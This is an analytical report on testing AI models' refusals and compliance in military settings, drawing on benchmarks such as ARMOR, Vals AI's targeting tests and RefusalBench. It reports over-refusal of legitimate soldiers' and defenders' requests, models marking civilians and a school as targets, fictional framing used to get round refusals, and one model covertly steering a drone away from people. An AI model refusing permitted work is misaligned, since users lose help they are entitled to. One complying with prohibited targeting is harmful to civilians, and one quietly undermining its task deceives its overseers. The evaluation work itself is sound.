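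The researchers turned these passages into 519 multiple-choice questions, trying to preserve the meaning of each rule while removing violent wording. They sorted the questions into 12 categories using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a description of decision-making that many armed forces teach. A model scores a point by picking the option that agrees with the rule, so ARMOR measures knowledge and judgement as well as willingness to reply. Rules of engagement for real operations are often secret, so a public test has to rely on general material, such as the Marine Corps training course that is one of ARMOR's sources.

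The researchers tested 21 commercial models and published accuracy figures for 20 of them, each averaged over the 12 categories. The figures range from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to 95.4% for Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models did better on questions about noticing facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than on questions about weighing one value against another or judging whether an attack was proportionate.

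The researchers list refusals for only six models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 9 questions (1.7%), DeepSeek R1 refused 7, Llama 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 6 each, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 3 and a version of Llama 4 refused 2. If the other models refused nothing and each model was asked each question once, these 33 refusals are 0.3% of 10,899 responses.

Wrong answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused more often than any other model, but it missed about 17.6% of the questions, so refusals can explain only about a tenth of its failures. The researchers warn that even rare refusals can matter because they tended to concentrate in questions about serious situations, such as when troops may open fire or how to handle detainees. However, 33 refusals across six models are too few to establish much of a pattern.

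The researchers point out that ARMOR's results are also weak evidence of whether a model would write a plan, follow a conversation over several turns or cope with someone trying to deceive it. They conclude that armed forces should not yet use general-purpose models for decision support without extra controls.

### Why the two tests disagree

At least two models were included in both tests. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. In ARMOR it chose the right option 94.3% of the time, so it refused at most about 6% of those questions, and it isn't among the six models with recorded refusals. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, but it had the second-highest number of refusals in ARMOR. The two tests therefore give different results for which models refuse more, as well as for how often models refuse.

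The refusal rates differ partly because of how the questions were chosen. EdgeRunner's veterans were looking for refusals, while the Virginia Tech researchers wanted to cover the rules, many of which concern harmless subjects, such as whether an officer may accept a gift from a contractor.

The form of the answer probably affects refusals too. Suppose the patrol leader asks what signs along a road suggest an ambush. To answer, the model has to list signs that an attacker could also use. If a tester instead offered four possible signs and asked which one the manual mentions, any sensitive content would already be in the question, and the model would only have to return a letter. Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for deflection, since a vague reply doesn't select an option.

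ARMOR's subject matter also makes refusal less likely. A question about the law of war often has a restrained answer, such as holding fire or protecting a prisoner, which a cautiously trained model can give without going against its training. The veterans' questions are more often about how violence works. The removal of violent wording probably widens the difference, much as milder wording may have raised the answer rates on EdgeRunner's variation set.

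Models also refuse very little in at least one test that asks for free text, so answer options are not the whole explanation. *FORTRESS*, the American company Scale AI's test of risks to national security and public safety, includes 500 harmless prompts and uses another model to check whether each reply is a refusal. Results for both this test and EdgeRunner's are available for three models. DeepSeek R1 refused 0.06% of the harmless prompts and 25.8% of the veterans' questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.4% and 60.3%, respectively. Llama 4 Maverick refused 4.95% of the harmless prompts, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard, and 52.5% of the veterans' questions.

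The two sets differ in many ways, and different models label the replies, so these pairs show only roughly how much refusal rates depend on what testers ask. Models also refuse some harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, refused 21.07% of them, the highest rate on the leaderboard, though Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4 refused 5.04%.

A fairly simple experiment would show how much the format contributes to the gap. EdgeRunner could make the veterans' questions multiple-choice, and the Virginia Tech researchers could ask their questions without answer options. If GPT-5 Mini then answered most of the veterans' questions, the format would explain much of the gap. If it still refused them, the gap would have to come from the questions' subjects and wording.

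### What people ask in the course of their work

Neither test estimates how often models refuse soldiers in their daily work. The closest published test built on real requests comes from civilian cyber defence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the requests while under attack, and every request had a legitimate defensive purpose.

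The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague replies and polite suggestions to consult a professional, so they correspond to EdgeRunner's refusals and deflections combined. The researchers identified such replies by searching for typical phrases, a method that EdgeRunner rejected as too crude when used alone.

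The average refusal rate was 12.2%, but it varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to break into) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs. A team that split its requests evenly between malicious software and logs would face a refusal rate of about 17%, while one that only read logs might never notice the problem. Rates would presumably differ at least as much between military units, so a logistics office could use a model for months without a refusal while a medical unit met one every day.

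The models also refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" more often, at 30.5% compared with 11.2% for the rest. The requests with these words may well have been more sensitive in other respects, since the comparison used different requests that students happened to write, though Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. A statistical model that used only such keywords and claims of permission predicted refusals poorly, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did much better. The language models apparently respond to how closely a request resembles something harmful, which depends only partly on individual words.

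Their most surprising result was that the models refused 21.8% of the time when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or taking part in an authorised competition, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them. This gives some reason to doubt that a soldier who identified herself would get more help than EdgeRunner's results suggest, at least when the only evidence is her own word.

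Students may have claimed to have permission mainly when they knew that a request was delicate, so the delicacy of the request, rather than the claim, could have caused the refusal. Campbell and colleagues tried to address this by rewording refused requests to remove the claims of permission, and they report that refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer the same request the next time. Repeating the requests in their original wording would have shown how large that part was.

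The highest reported refusal rate deserves the most caution. The models refused 50% of requests that combined an alarming word with a claim of permission. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained an alarming word and only about ten of those also claimed permission, so the 50% would represent about five refusals.

The students also used models from 2024, and they were defending computers, so the 12% refusal rate in their contest can't be assumed to hold for an infantry company. The study is useful to armed forces mainly because it shows that someone can collect real requests, run them through several models and report the refusals by task.

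### Newer models, and the ones governments get

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The most recent ones in EdgeRunner's test, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus, date from late 2025, and ARMOR tested many older ones. EdgeRunner has not published their successors' results on the veterans' questions, and we can't safely guess them. In 2026 Vals AI, an American testing firm, asked models to mark military targets in images. Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6% of its replies to satellite pictures and Opus 5.5 in 92%, while xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13% over the same period, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra marked a target in only 6% of its replies to plain requests about drone images, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness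 Revealed*. Marking a target is a very different task from answering a medic, but such large changes in both directions are a good reason to test every new version.

Even less is public about the versions that armed forces use. A senior official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). It is unclear from the official's reported remarks whether "guardrails" meant usage rules, runtime filters or trained behaviour. OpenAI's agreement for the unclassified Genai.mil portal lifted many of the usual restrictions on use but left some safeguards in place, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. A model can still refuse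 requests that its contract permits, so soldiers using the portal might meet nearly as many refusals as the public does, or hardly any.

The Intercept (2026) obtained a Pentagon contract document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security, as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it never agreed to this wording and that the document appears to be an earlier draft by the Pentagon. A Pentagon representative also says the phrase is in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI has not released the full contract, so outsiders can't check who is right.

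The phrase would have been hard to enforce in any case, because the document gives no number and doesn't describe the requests that the models should accept. A 5% refusal rate on the veterans' questions would be far lower than any EdgeRunner found among the public models, but the same rate on ordinary office requests would annoy users every day. To check such a promise, the Pentagon would have to name a set of questions, a model version and a scoring method in the contract.

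The makers of specialised military models have been no more open about refusals lately. In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a downloadable model trained on Army data. According to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, the model makes up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests. The announcement refers readers to a separate report for details but gives no refusal rate, although the company had argued five months earlier that refusals were a central reason to build such models.

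## Do the same models refuse what they should refuse?

A model that refuses a medic's question about a blast wound may still help someone it should turn away. EdgeRunner's test can't detect this, but other testers have looked for it. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in November 2026 that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop them from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026).

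Vals AI, whose customers include parts of the US government, tested models on tasks closer to military work. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), the researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked 14 commercial models to find people and military targets in drone and satellite pictures. The models came from eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

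### What the guardrails are for

Finding a person or building an accurate weapon has usually required scarce, expensive experts. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that this expense has protected people more than secrecy has. Photographs, posts and account details that could lead to someone's home are often free or cheap, but an analyst had to read and connect them. If a model can do that work in minutes, a small armed group can afford it too.

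In one Anthropic capability test, models read invented social media posts from fictional protest movements, worked out which accounts belonged to the same person, and ranked the people by how much they would interest an intelligence service. A typical sample ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

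In another test, models had to work out where a photograph was taken from the picture alone. Across 6,000 photographs, half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the right place. For the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street pictures, the equivalent figure is 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players had different pictures and could look around the scene.

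Models also tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. At least one of six models came within a kilometre of the home for 135 users, or 8%. Anthropic attributes 23 of those to luck, which leaves about 6.6%. That share is small, but someone looking for dissidents or off-duty soldiers could run the same search on a very large number of people and act only on the hits.

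Anthropic had models write flight software for a simulated drone that had to strike a vehicle. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Across all nine difficulty levels, it hit on 20% of 540 launches, while Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3 hit on 1.6%. Camouflage, evasive driving and decoys defeated almost every attempt by every model.

Anthropic did not measure whether people do better at these tasks with a model than without one, and it acknowledges that simulations can't replace tests on real hardware. But it regards the results as a lower bound, because the models did the weapons tasks alone and without the internet. Anthropic has an interest in the results, since it uses them to argue for keeping advanced chips from China and for caution about downloadable models, which compete with its own. Still, the company's investigators have already caught people using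 Claude for surveillance and weapons development, so the danger extends beyond tests.

### What Vals AI asked the models to do

Jaff and Ozerov built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved almost 200 views of it from attack drones, bombers and observation drones, and used an image model to make them look like real footage. They then asked each model to mark the military targets. They also tried some real footage from the war.

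In a longer survey test, a model looked at a series of pictures from an observation drone and reported whether it saw people. Each time it reported someone, the next picture showed the same place after an air strike, with craters and motionless bodies. In one version, the model also chose where the drone should fly next.

The satellite test used real pictures of Minab, a town in southern Iran where a primary school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The pictures dated from 2024 and 2025, when a wall had already separated the school from the compound for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The researchers asked for military targets, sometimes no more than three. They counted the school as marked if a model drew a box that covered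 the building or placed a point inside its outline. Each model had 32 trials with plain instructions and 32 with a fictional framing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

The table gives results for six of the models under plain instructions, as reported by NDTV and Albeu's Albanian news article *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

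| Model | Developer | Marked at least one target in drone pictures (%) | Marked the school (% of 32 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of its 32 trials, more than any other model. No provider's filter blocked any request in the three tests.

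Press accounts tend to treat all this as one failure. *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, calls Anthropic's models the worst performers, although the table shows two Chinese models marking targets in drone pictures more often. *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), a Russian report from CNews, says in its headline that the models guided drones onto an ambulance, but they only marked ambulances in pictures.

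Vals AI's results involve three separate failures. A model may agree to a task that its provider prohibits, it may mark the wrong object, and the provider may have no filter to stop the request. A model that correctly marks a tank for an anonymous customer has still broken the provider's rules. If the customer is an authorised analyst, the request may be allowed, but the model could still mark a school by mistake. More accurate image recognition would fix that mistake, but it would also make the results more dangerous in the hands of an anonymous customer.

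### Agreeing to a prohibited task

The drone column in the table measures willingness by counting replies that marked at least one target, whether or not the target was a proper one. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models marked targets as soon as the researchers asked. A fictional framing raised compliance sharply, from 6% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra.

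Whether a model was wrong to agree depends on the provider's rules and on who is asking. NDTV reports that Anthropic announced rules on 8 October that bar customers from using Claude to build targeting software or to turn drones into weapons. Anthropic accepts that Vals AI's examples broke its rules, although marking a picture isn't quite the same as building software. The same request could be legitimate from an agency whose contract covers it. Vals AI sent its requests as an ordinary customer would, so its results are about what the public can get.

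Some members of the public also have good reasons to ask. A journalist checking a government's claims about troop movements may want a model to mark every armoured vehicle in a satellite picture, and her request would look much like Vals AI's. A refusal would inconvenience her, though she could probably count the vehicles herself. The case for refusing is much stronger when the pictures come from an attack drone, because few people outside a war need to know what such a drone should hit.

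The survey test most clearly isolates the models' willingness. The models only had to report whether people were visible, although NDTV writes that they went on identifying civilians as military targets after seeing them wounded or killed. When they said yes, they were often right, so if they failed, it was by continuing to answer once they could see what happened after each report.

Under plain instructions, GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating from the 7th round, GPT-6.1 Sol from the 9th and Claude Opus 5.5 at the 18th, according to Albeu. Five other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, continued to the end of a sequence of about 30 rounds. Kimi's written reasoning mentioned people lying on the ground and the need not to overthink safety. Four adults and two small children had been hit in the fictional scene by the time Opus 5.5 stopped and wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation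 step before strikes on people".

In the version where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon controlled the drone's route, it never refused, but it began sending the drone only to places where there was nobody to report. A count of refusals would not have shown this evasion. It spared people in this scene, but a commander who relied on such a model to find people would not know that it was avoiding them.

Vals AI did not ask the models to decide on a strike, which it notes they typically refuse to do. But a weapon system could use their marks to make that decision, so a guardrail that covers only the final decision does little to stop someone who needs a model for the earlier steps.

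The order of the developers is loosely similar to that in EdgeRunner's test, where OpenAI's models were among the most reluctant and DeepSeek's was the most willing of the public models. This suggests that some developers train their models to be more cautious about violence in general, which raises false refusals and lowers wrongful compliance. The two tests used different models and very different tasks, so this is only weak evidence.

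Target marking on satellite pictures rose sharply between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Jaff and Ozerov connect this rise with Anthropic's January 2026 rewrite of the constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave. They say the new version lacks the old one's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but Anthropic surely changed much else between the two models. Opus 5.5 may also mark more targets because it is better at recognizing what a satellite picture contains. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's question about the constitution.

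### Marking the wrong object

In one of the drone scenes, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, and elsewhere it marked ambulances and medical staff. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. These are mistakes for any user, including an armed force with full legal authority to look for targets. Vals AI warns that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, so these examples don't show how often the models make such mistakes.

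The result for the school is firmer because the researchers showed it repeatedly and counted the marks. Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 trials, with a usual margin of error of about 16 percentage points, or a range of 53% to 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro marked it in 11 of 32, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the margin covers only chance variation in replies about this one site, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how often the model would mark a school in another town.

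The scoring rule may also count some carelessly drawn boxes as mistaking the school for a barracks. The school stands right beside the compound, so a model that drew one large box around the compound could cover the school without misidentifying it. This makes no difference to someone aiming at the contents of the box, but it matters more to a developer, who would correct careless drawing differently from a failure to recognise a playground. Albeu notes that one of the pictures showed a playground with children.

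OpenAI's models never marked the school under plain instructions, but they mostly refused the task or returned empty lists, according to CNews. When they complied under the fictional framing, GPT-6 Astra marked the school in 9 of 32 trials, GPT-6 Luna in 11 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 13. Those rates, from 28% to 41%, are close to those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 under plain instructions. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have avoided marking the school by declining the task, and there is no sign that they recognised it any better than those models did.

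Even the zeros leave some uncertainty. A model that marked the school 9% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never marking it in 32 trials.

Opus 5.5 looks worse than the others at this site, even after allowing for how readily it marks targets. It marked at least one target in 92% of its replies to satellite pictures and marked the school in 69%. If both figures describe the same trials, three out of four replies that marked anything included the school. A fair comparison would make the same calculation for every model and also count the military buildings each one correctly marked, since a model can make fewer mistakes by marking very little.

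### Lacking a filter

All refusals in the study came from the models themselves. A runtime filter could still have blocked a request after someone had persuaded the model to comply. Providers already run such filters on requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Vals AI encountered none on requests about targeting.

This is a little surprising in Anthropic's case. In September, two months before Vals AI published, Anthropic reported that it had added filters to block weapons development after finding that people had misused Claude for it. Most likely, those filters target engineering work, such as writing guidance software, and a request to mark objects in a picture doesn't resemble such work. Anthropic expected the filters to be imperfect because the same engineering has ordinary uses.

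If a filter caused Claude 4.5 Sonnet's blank replies in EdgeRunner's test, Anthropic's filters have blocked some legitimate questions from soldiers while letting through, in another test, requests for targets that the company prohibits. But the two tests used different models and probably different filters, and nobody has run both sets of requests through the same system.

CNews reports that Jaff and Ozerov want providers to block requests to find every military target in an image. A filter could probably recognise such a blunt request, though it would also hinder journalists who count armoured vehicles. The survey test would be much harder to catch, because a mountain rescue team might also ask whether people are visible in a drone picture. A filter couldn't tell the two apart from a single request. It would have to follow the whole sequence and detect the craters.

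A downloaded model may have no filter, and its trained refusal might be weak too, since the small models from DeepSeek and Thinking Machines were both among the most willing in the drone test. Kimi K3, the older Moonshot model in Anthropic's tests, was well behind the best models at flight software but close to them on the easier versions of the account-linking task. So a provider's filter may already give little protection against surveillance.

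A company that doesn't block a request may still be monitoring it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they ban or suspend customers who break their rules, and a company can review traffic afterwards without the customer noticing. A later ban may stop someone who needs the model for months, but it is less effective against someone who only needs a few thousand pictures marked in an afternoon.

### How the companies replied

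Jaff told Bloomberg that he had the idea in late October, while trying out models on robotics tasks. Vals AI gave the companies its results on 1 November and waited about two weeks to publish them. One company, which the researchers do not name, called the problem one of the most serious gaps in its protections.

Anthropic's spokesperson, Eduardo Maia Silva, called the results "not acceptable" and said the examples clearly broke the company's rules. He said Anthropic had begun work on more safeguards before the report came out. He also said today's best models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. The company told Bloomberg that the study tested Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real operation. That is a fair reply about the school, but it doesn't address the finding on willingness, because a model with perfect image recognition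 would still have done the prohibited task.

OpenAI said that it forbids using its public models to facilitate violence or for national security purposes it has not approved. It is working on changes to how its models handle requests about drones and drone software, including requests disguised as fiction. These changes address the weakness that Vals AI found in OpenAI's models, which mostly refused plain requests. Neither company has yet published results showing that its new measures work.

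Google gave a narrower reply, saying that it prohibits unlawful uses of its systems and their use in autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That wording might well allow marking targets for a person to review, so it is harder to say how many of Gemini's replies broke a rule. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg.

### What the results leave open for armed forces

Vals AI tested models that the public can buy or download and, according to NDTV, had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments. Those versions probably refuse less, but the study gives no reason to think that they are better at telling a school from a barracks. An agency that plans to use one on satellite pictures would have to test that itself, with its own pictures and its own staff checking the marks.

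The study also involved no real weapon. General-purpose models are currently too slow for live targeting, and the computers on board drones are too limited. Jaff and Ozerov worry more about a slower route, in which someone uses a commercial model to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then trains a small, fast system on the labels. If the commercial model labelled ambulances as targets, the small system would learn to do the same, and nobody would see a refusal or a blocked request at the moment of use. This danger is plausible, but Jaff and Ozerov did not build such a system. They also did not test whether the models' replies met the legal standard for targeting.

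It also offers no evidence about why the United States struck the school in Minab. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the US military used in the campaign, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That doesn't show that Claude suggested the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators found two central failures: staff missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and military computer systems did not share information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames outdated information and the people who reviewed it. In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI, reporting that some of the staff involved had relied too heavily on Maven, according to IBTimes UK.

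These accounts differ on how much the software mattered, but they mostly describe people working from old information. Vals AI gave its models recent pictures, taken after the wall went up. A model that never marked the school in those pictures might still have marked it in an older one, taken when the building looked like part of the base.

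## How can a tester tell better judgement from fewer refusals?

A model that never refused and a model with excellent judgement about what to refuse would both get a perfect score on EdgeRunner's questions. To tell them apart, a tester also needs requests that a model should decline, and these requests should resemble the lawful ones as closely as possible.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes better judgement from fewer refusals in civilian models by asking both safe and unsafe questions. Its 250 safe questions sound dangerous, such as one about killing a Python process (a running computer program). Its 200 unsafe questions change the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the process with a person. An early Mistral model fully or partly refused only 1.6% of the safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. With a standing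 instruction to behave safely, it complied less with the unsafe questions but refused 18.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4 refused 8.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones, so it was much better at telling them apart.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives three models 200 lawful requests and 200 similar requests that they should decline. The tester counts how many of each kind every model answered and how many it refused. Each row gives one model's four counts, which are invented.

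| Model | Lawful, answered | Lawful, refused | Forbidden, answered | Forbidden, refused | Difference in answer rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 110 | 10 | 190 | 45% − 5% = 40 points |
| B | 180 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 90% − 60% = 30 points |
| C | 160 | 40 | 20 | 180 | 80% − 10% = 70 points |

B answers the most lawful requests, but it also answers 120 of the forbidden ones. It comes last when the tester subtracts the answer rate on forbidden requests from the answer rate on lawful ones. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. A model scores 0 if it answers everything, refuses everything or refuses at random.

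With 200 requests of each kind, the margin of error on each difference is 7 or 8 points. C is clearly ahead, but A's lead over B could be luck.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used the same subtraction on 19 real models. It contains 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the target protein changes from benign to borderline to dual-use. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but it refused the benign requests almost as often as the dual-use ones, so its J was only 0.038 (3.8 points). xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% overall and had the highest J, 0.787.

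A new version can also refuse more requests without showing better judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. Opus 4.7 also refused 76.6% of benign requests, up from 33.3%, and J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same stated reason, so a filter may account for many of them, and an agency with different filters could get different results.

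### Judgement and willingness

J has a weakness of its own, because it can rise when a model has only become less reluctant. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two effects. If H is the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses and F is the share of lawful ones that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

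where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 97.5% becomes 1.96). A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

In the invented example, d′ is 1.52 for A, 1.03 for B and 2.12 for C. Suppose A's developer makes it refuse less readily, changing nothing else, until it makes each kind of error about 22% of the time. Its J rises from 40 to 55 points, but its d′ is still 1.52. A developer who reported only J could present the rise as better judgement.

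These formulas assume that both kinds of request follow normal curves with the same spread. A tester can check this roughly by running the same model at several levels of reluctance and seeing whether d′ stays the same.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did something similar with 13 models, keeping the requests fixed and varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Every model refused more readily when the instructions prioritised refusing than when they prioritised answering. The effect on d′ was small and differed between models. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1, the effect of the kind of instruction was 0.29 on c and 0.08 on d′, while the effect of the choice of model on d′ was 0.91. More precise instructions also made models refuse more readily, without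 reliably helping them tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

If this holds for military work, telling a model that it serves soldiers would mostly make it answer more requests of every kind. But Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test any military instructions. They also tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from ten downloadable models.

Testers can avoid the formulas by comparing models that are equally safe. For example, the 2026 paper *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* compares two training methods that left a model about equally resistant to harmful requests. The model refused 99% of a difficult set of harmless prompts after one method and 66% after the other. The second method is clearly better, but the model had refused 53% before training, so some of the resulting safety may still have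 come from added reluctance.

### Writing the pairs

A military pair might be two requests to draft a notice to residents before an attack. The lawful request is for a notice that directs them out of the area, and the forbidden one is for a notice that directs them into it. The subject and most of the words are the same, so a model that refuses based on the subject alone will treat both requests alike.

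The lawful prompt in each pair must not be obviously lawful. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which describes how to build such pairs, warns against harmless prompts that state a protective purpose, because models hardly ever refuse them. Models refused harmless prompts with ambiguous framing, which shared sensitive words with their harmful partners, 18% to 20% of the time. Weidener and colleagues also checked that their three kinds of request did not differ noticeably in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one kind.

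The forbidden requests in a test need as much care as the permitted ones, and they often get less. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents 580 safe and unsafe prompts but uses the unsafe ones only to check that the tested models work properly. If unsafe requests are too blatant, almost every model will refuse them and the tester will learn little. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a collection of safety tests called HELM Safety, found pass rates of 92% to 94% on the refusal sets that had become too easy, compared with 67% on a harder one.

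Military tests have used both lawful and unlawful requests, but apparently only in separate studies. EdgeRunner's veterans supplied lawful requests, while *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that used only unlawful ones. Its 322 prompts were meant to draw out violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians, and most of the eight models refused more than 90% of them. A tester can't measure judgement by comparing the two studies' results, because the requests differ in much more than their lawfulness. A model could also do well on overt violations and still fail on a request that looks routine.

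### What each mistake costs

J gives both kinds of error equal weight, but forbidden requests are probably rare among a unit's own staff. Suppose the staff send 10,000 requests, of which 10 are forbidden. Model C refuses 1,998 of the 9,990 lawful requests and answers one forbidden request. Model B refuses 999 lawful requests and answers six forbidden ones. Switching from C to B therefore avoids 999 false refusals but adds five wrongful compliances. The switch is worthwhile only if one wrongful compliance does less harm than about 200 false refusals (999 / 5).

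If the average false refusal wastes two minutes, 200 of them waste less than seven hours of work. Losing that much time is well worth it to prevent help with a massacre, but may not be worth it to prevent a minor breach of office rules. A single false refusal could also lead to a casualty's death. So a tester should group both false refusals and failures to refuse by severity before weighing them against each other.

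The threshold also depends heavily on the share of forbidden requests. If 100 requests in 10,000 were forbidden instead of 10, moving to B would avoid 990 false refusals and add 50 wrongful compliances, so B would be better only if one wrongful compliance did less harm than about 20 false refusals. None of the tests described here measures that share on a military network. It would presumably rise sharply if someone stole a laptop with the model on it.

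B may not be the best way to get those 999 extra answers. If C's developer could get it to answer 90% of lawful requests, as B does, while keeping d′ at 2.12, C would answer only about 20% of the forbidden ones, adding one wrongful compliance instead of five.

Someone who means harm can also ask repeatedly. If each attempt on C had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Replies to the same request aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But a tester who scores only single attempts will probably overestimate how safe C is against a persistent user.

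### Who decides what a model should decline?

All of these calculations assume that someone has correctly labelled each request. For armed forces, the obvious starting point for those labels is the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article by Shoker and Dorsey on the international law blog Opinio Juris, names three of its principles. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

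These principles govern what people do in war, so a tester has to adapt them to text. An instructor who asks how armies have used human shields breaks no law, and it isn't wrong for a model to explain it to her. The label should therefore depend on what the user is asking for help with.

Rules of engagement usually permit less than the law does. They can change from week to week, and a commander may restrict them further but can't make an unlawful attack lawful. The provider's usage policy may also forbid what the law permits, which is how Vals AI could fault models for marking genuine military targets. ARMOR 2025 counts any refusal as a failure, so a model can't get credit for declining an unlawful order.

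Suppose a platoon leader asks for a plan to search a house at night. The law of war may permit the search, while the rules of engagement require local police to be present. The provider may have no rule about searches, and the commander may have suspended searches last week. If the tester labels the request under each of these standards, instead of choosing one and hiding the others, the buyer can see which rule, if any, a refusal upheld.

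Testers can't reasonably expect a model's training to cover an order issued last week, so they should include temporary rules in the request or the system prompt and check whether the model follows them. They should judge its trained behaviour only against the law of war and the provider's lasting rules. At least two military lawyers should independently set the legal label for each request, because a request on which they disagree is poor evidence against a model.

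A model's score can change greatly depending on which requests are labelled as ones it should refuse. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with no defensive or medical purpose, which any well-behaved model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use requests, which kept a legitimate research context. Its J is 0.922 if the 15 blatant requests count as the forbidden half and 0.132 if the dual-use ones do. Grok 4.20 comes first either way. Gemini's result depends on whether a model ought to refuse a researcher who has a plausible reason to ask, which the test can't determine.

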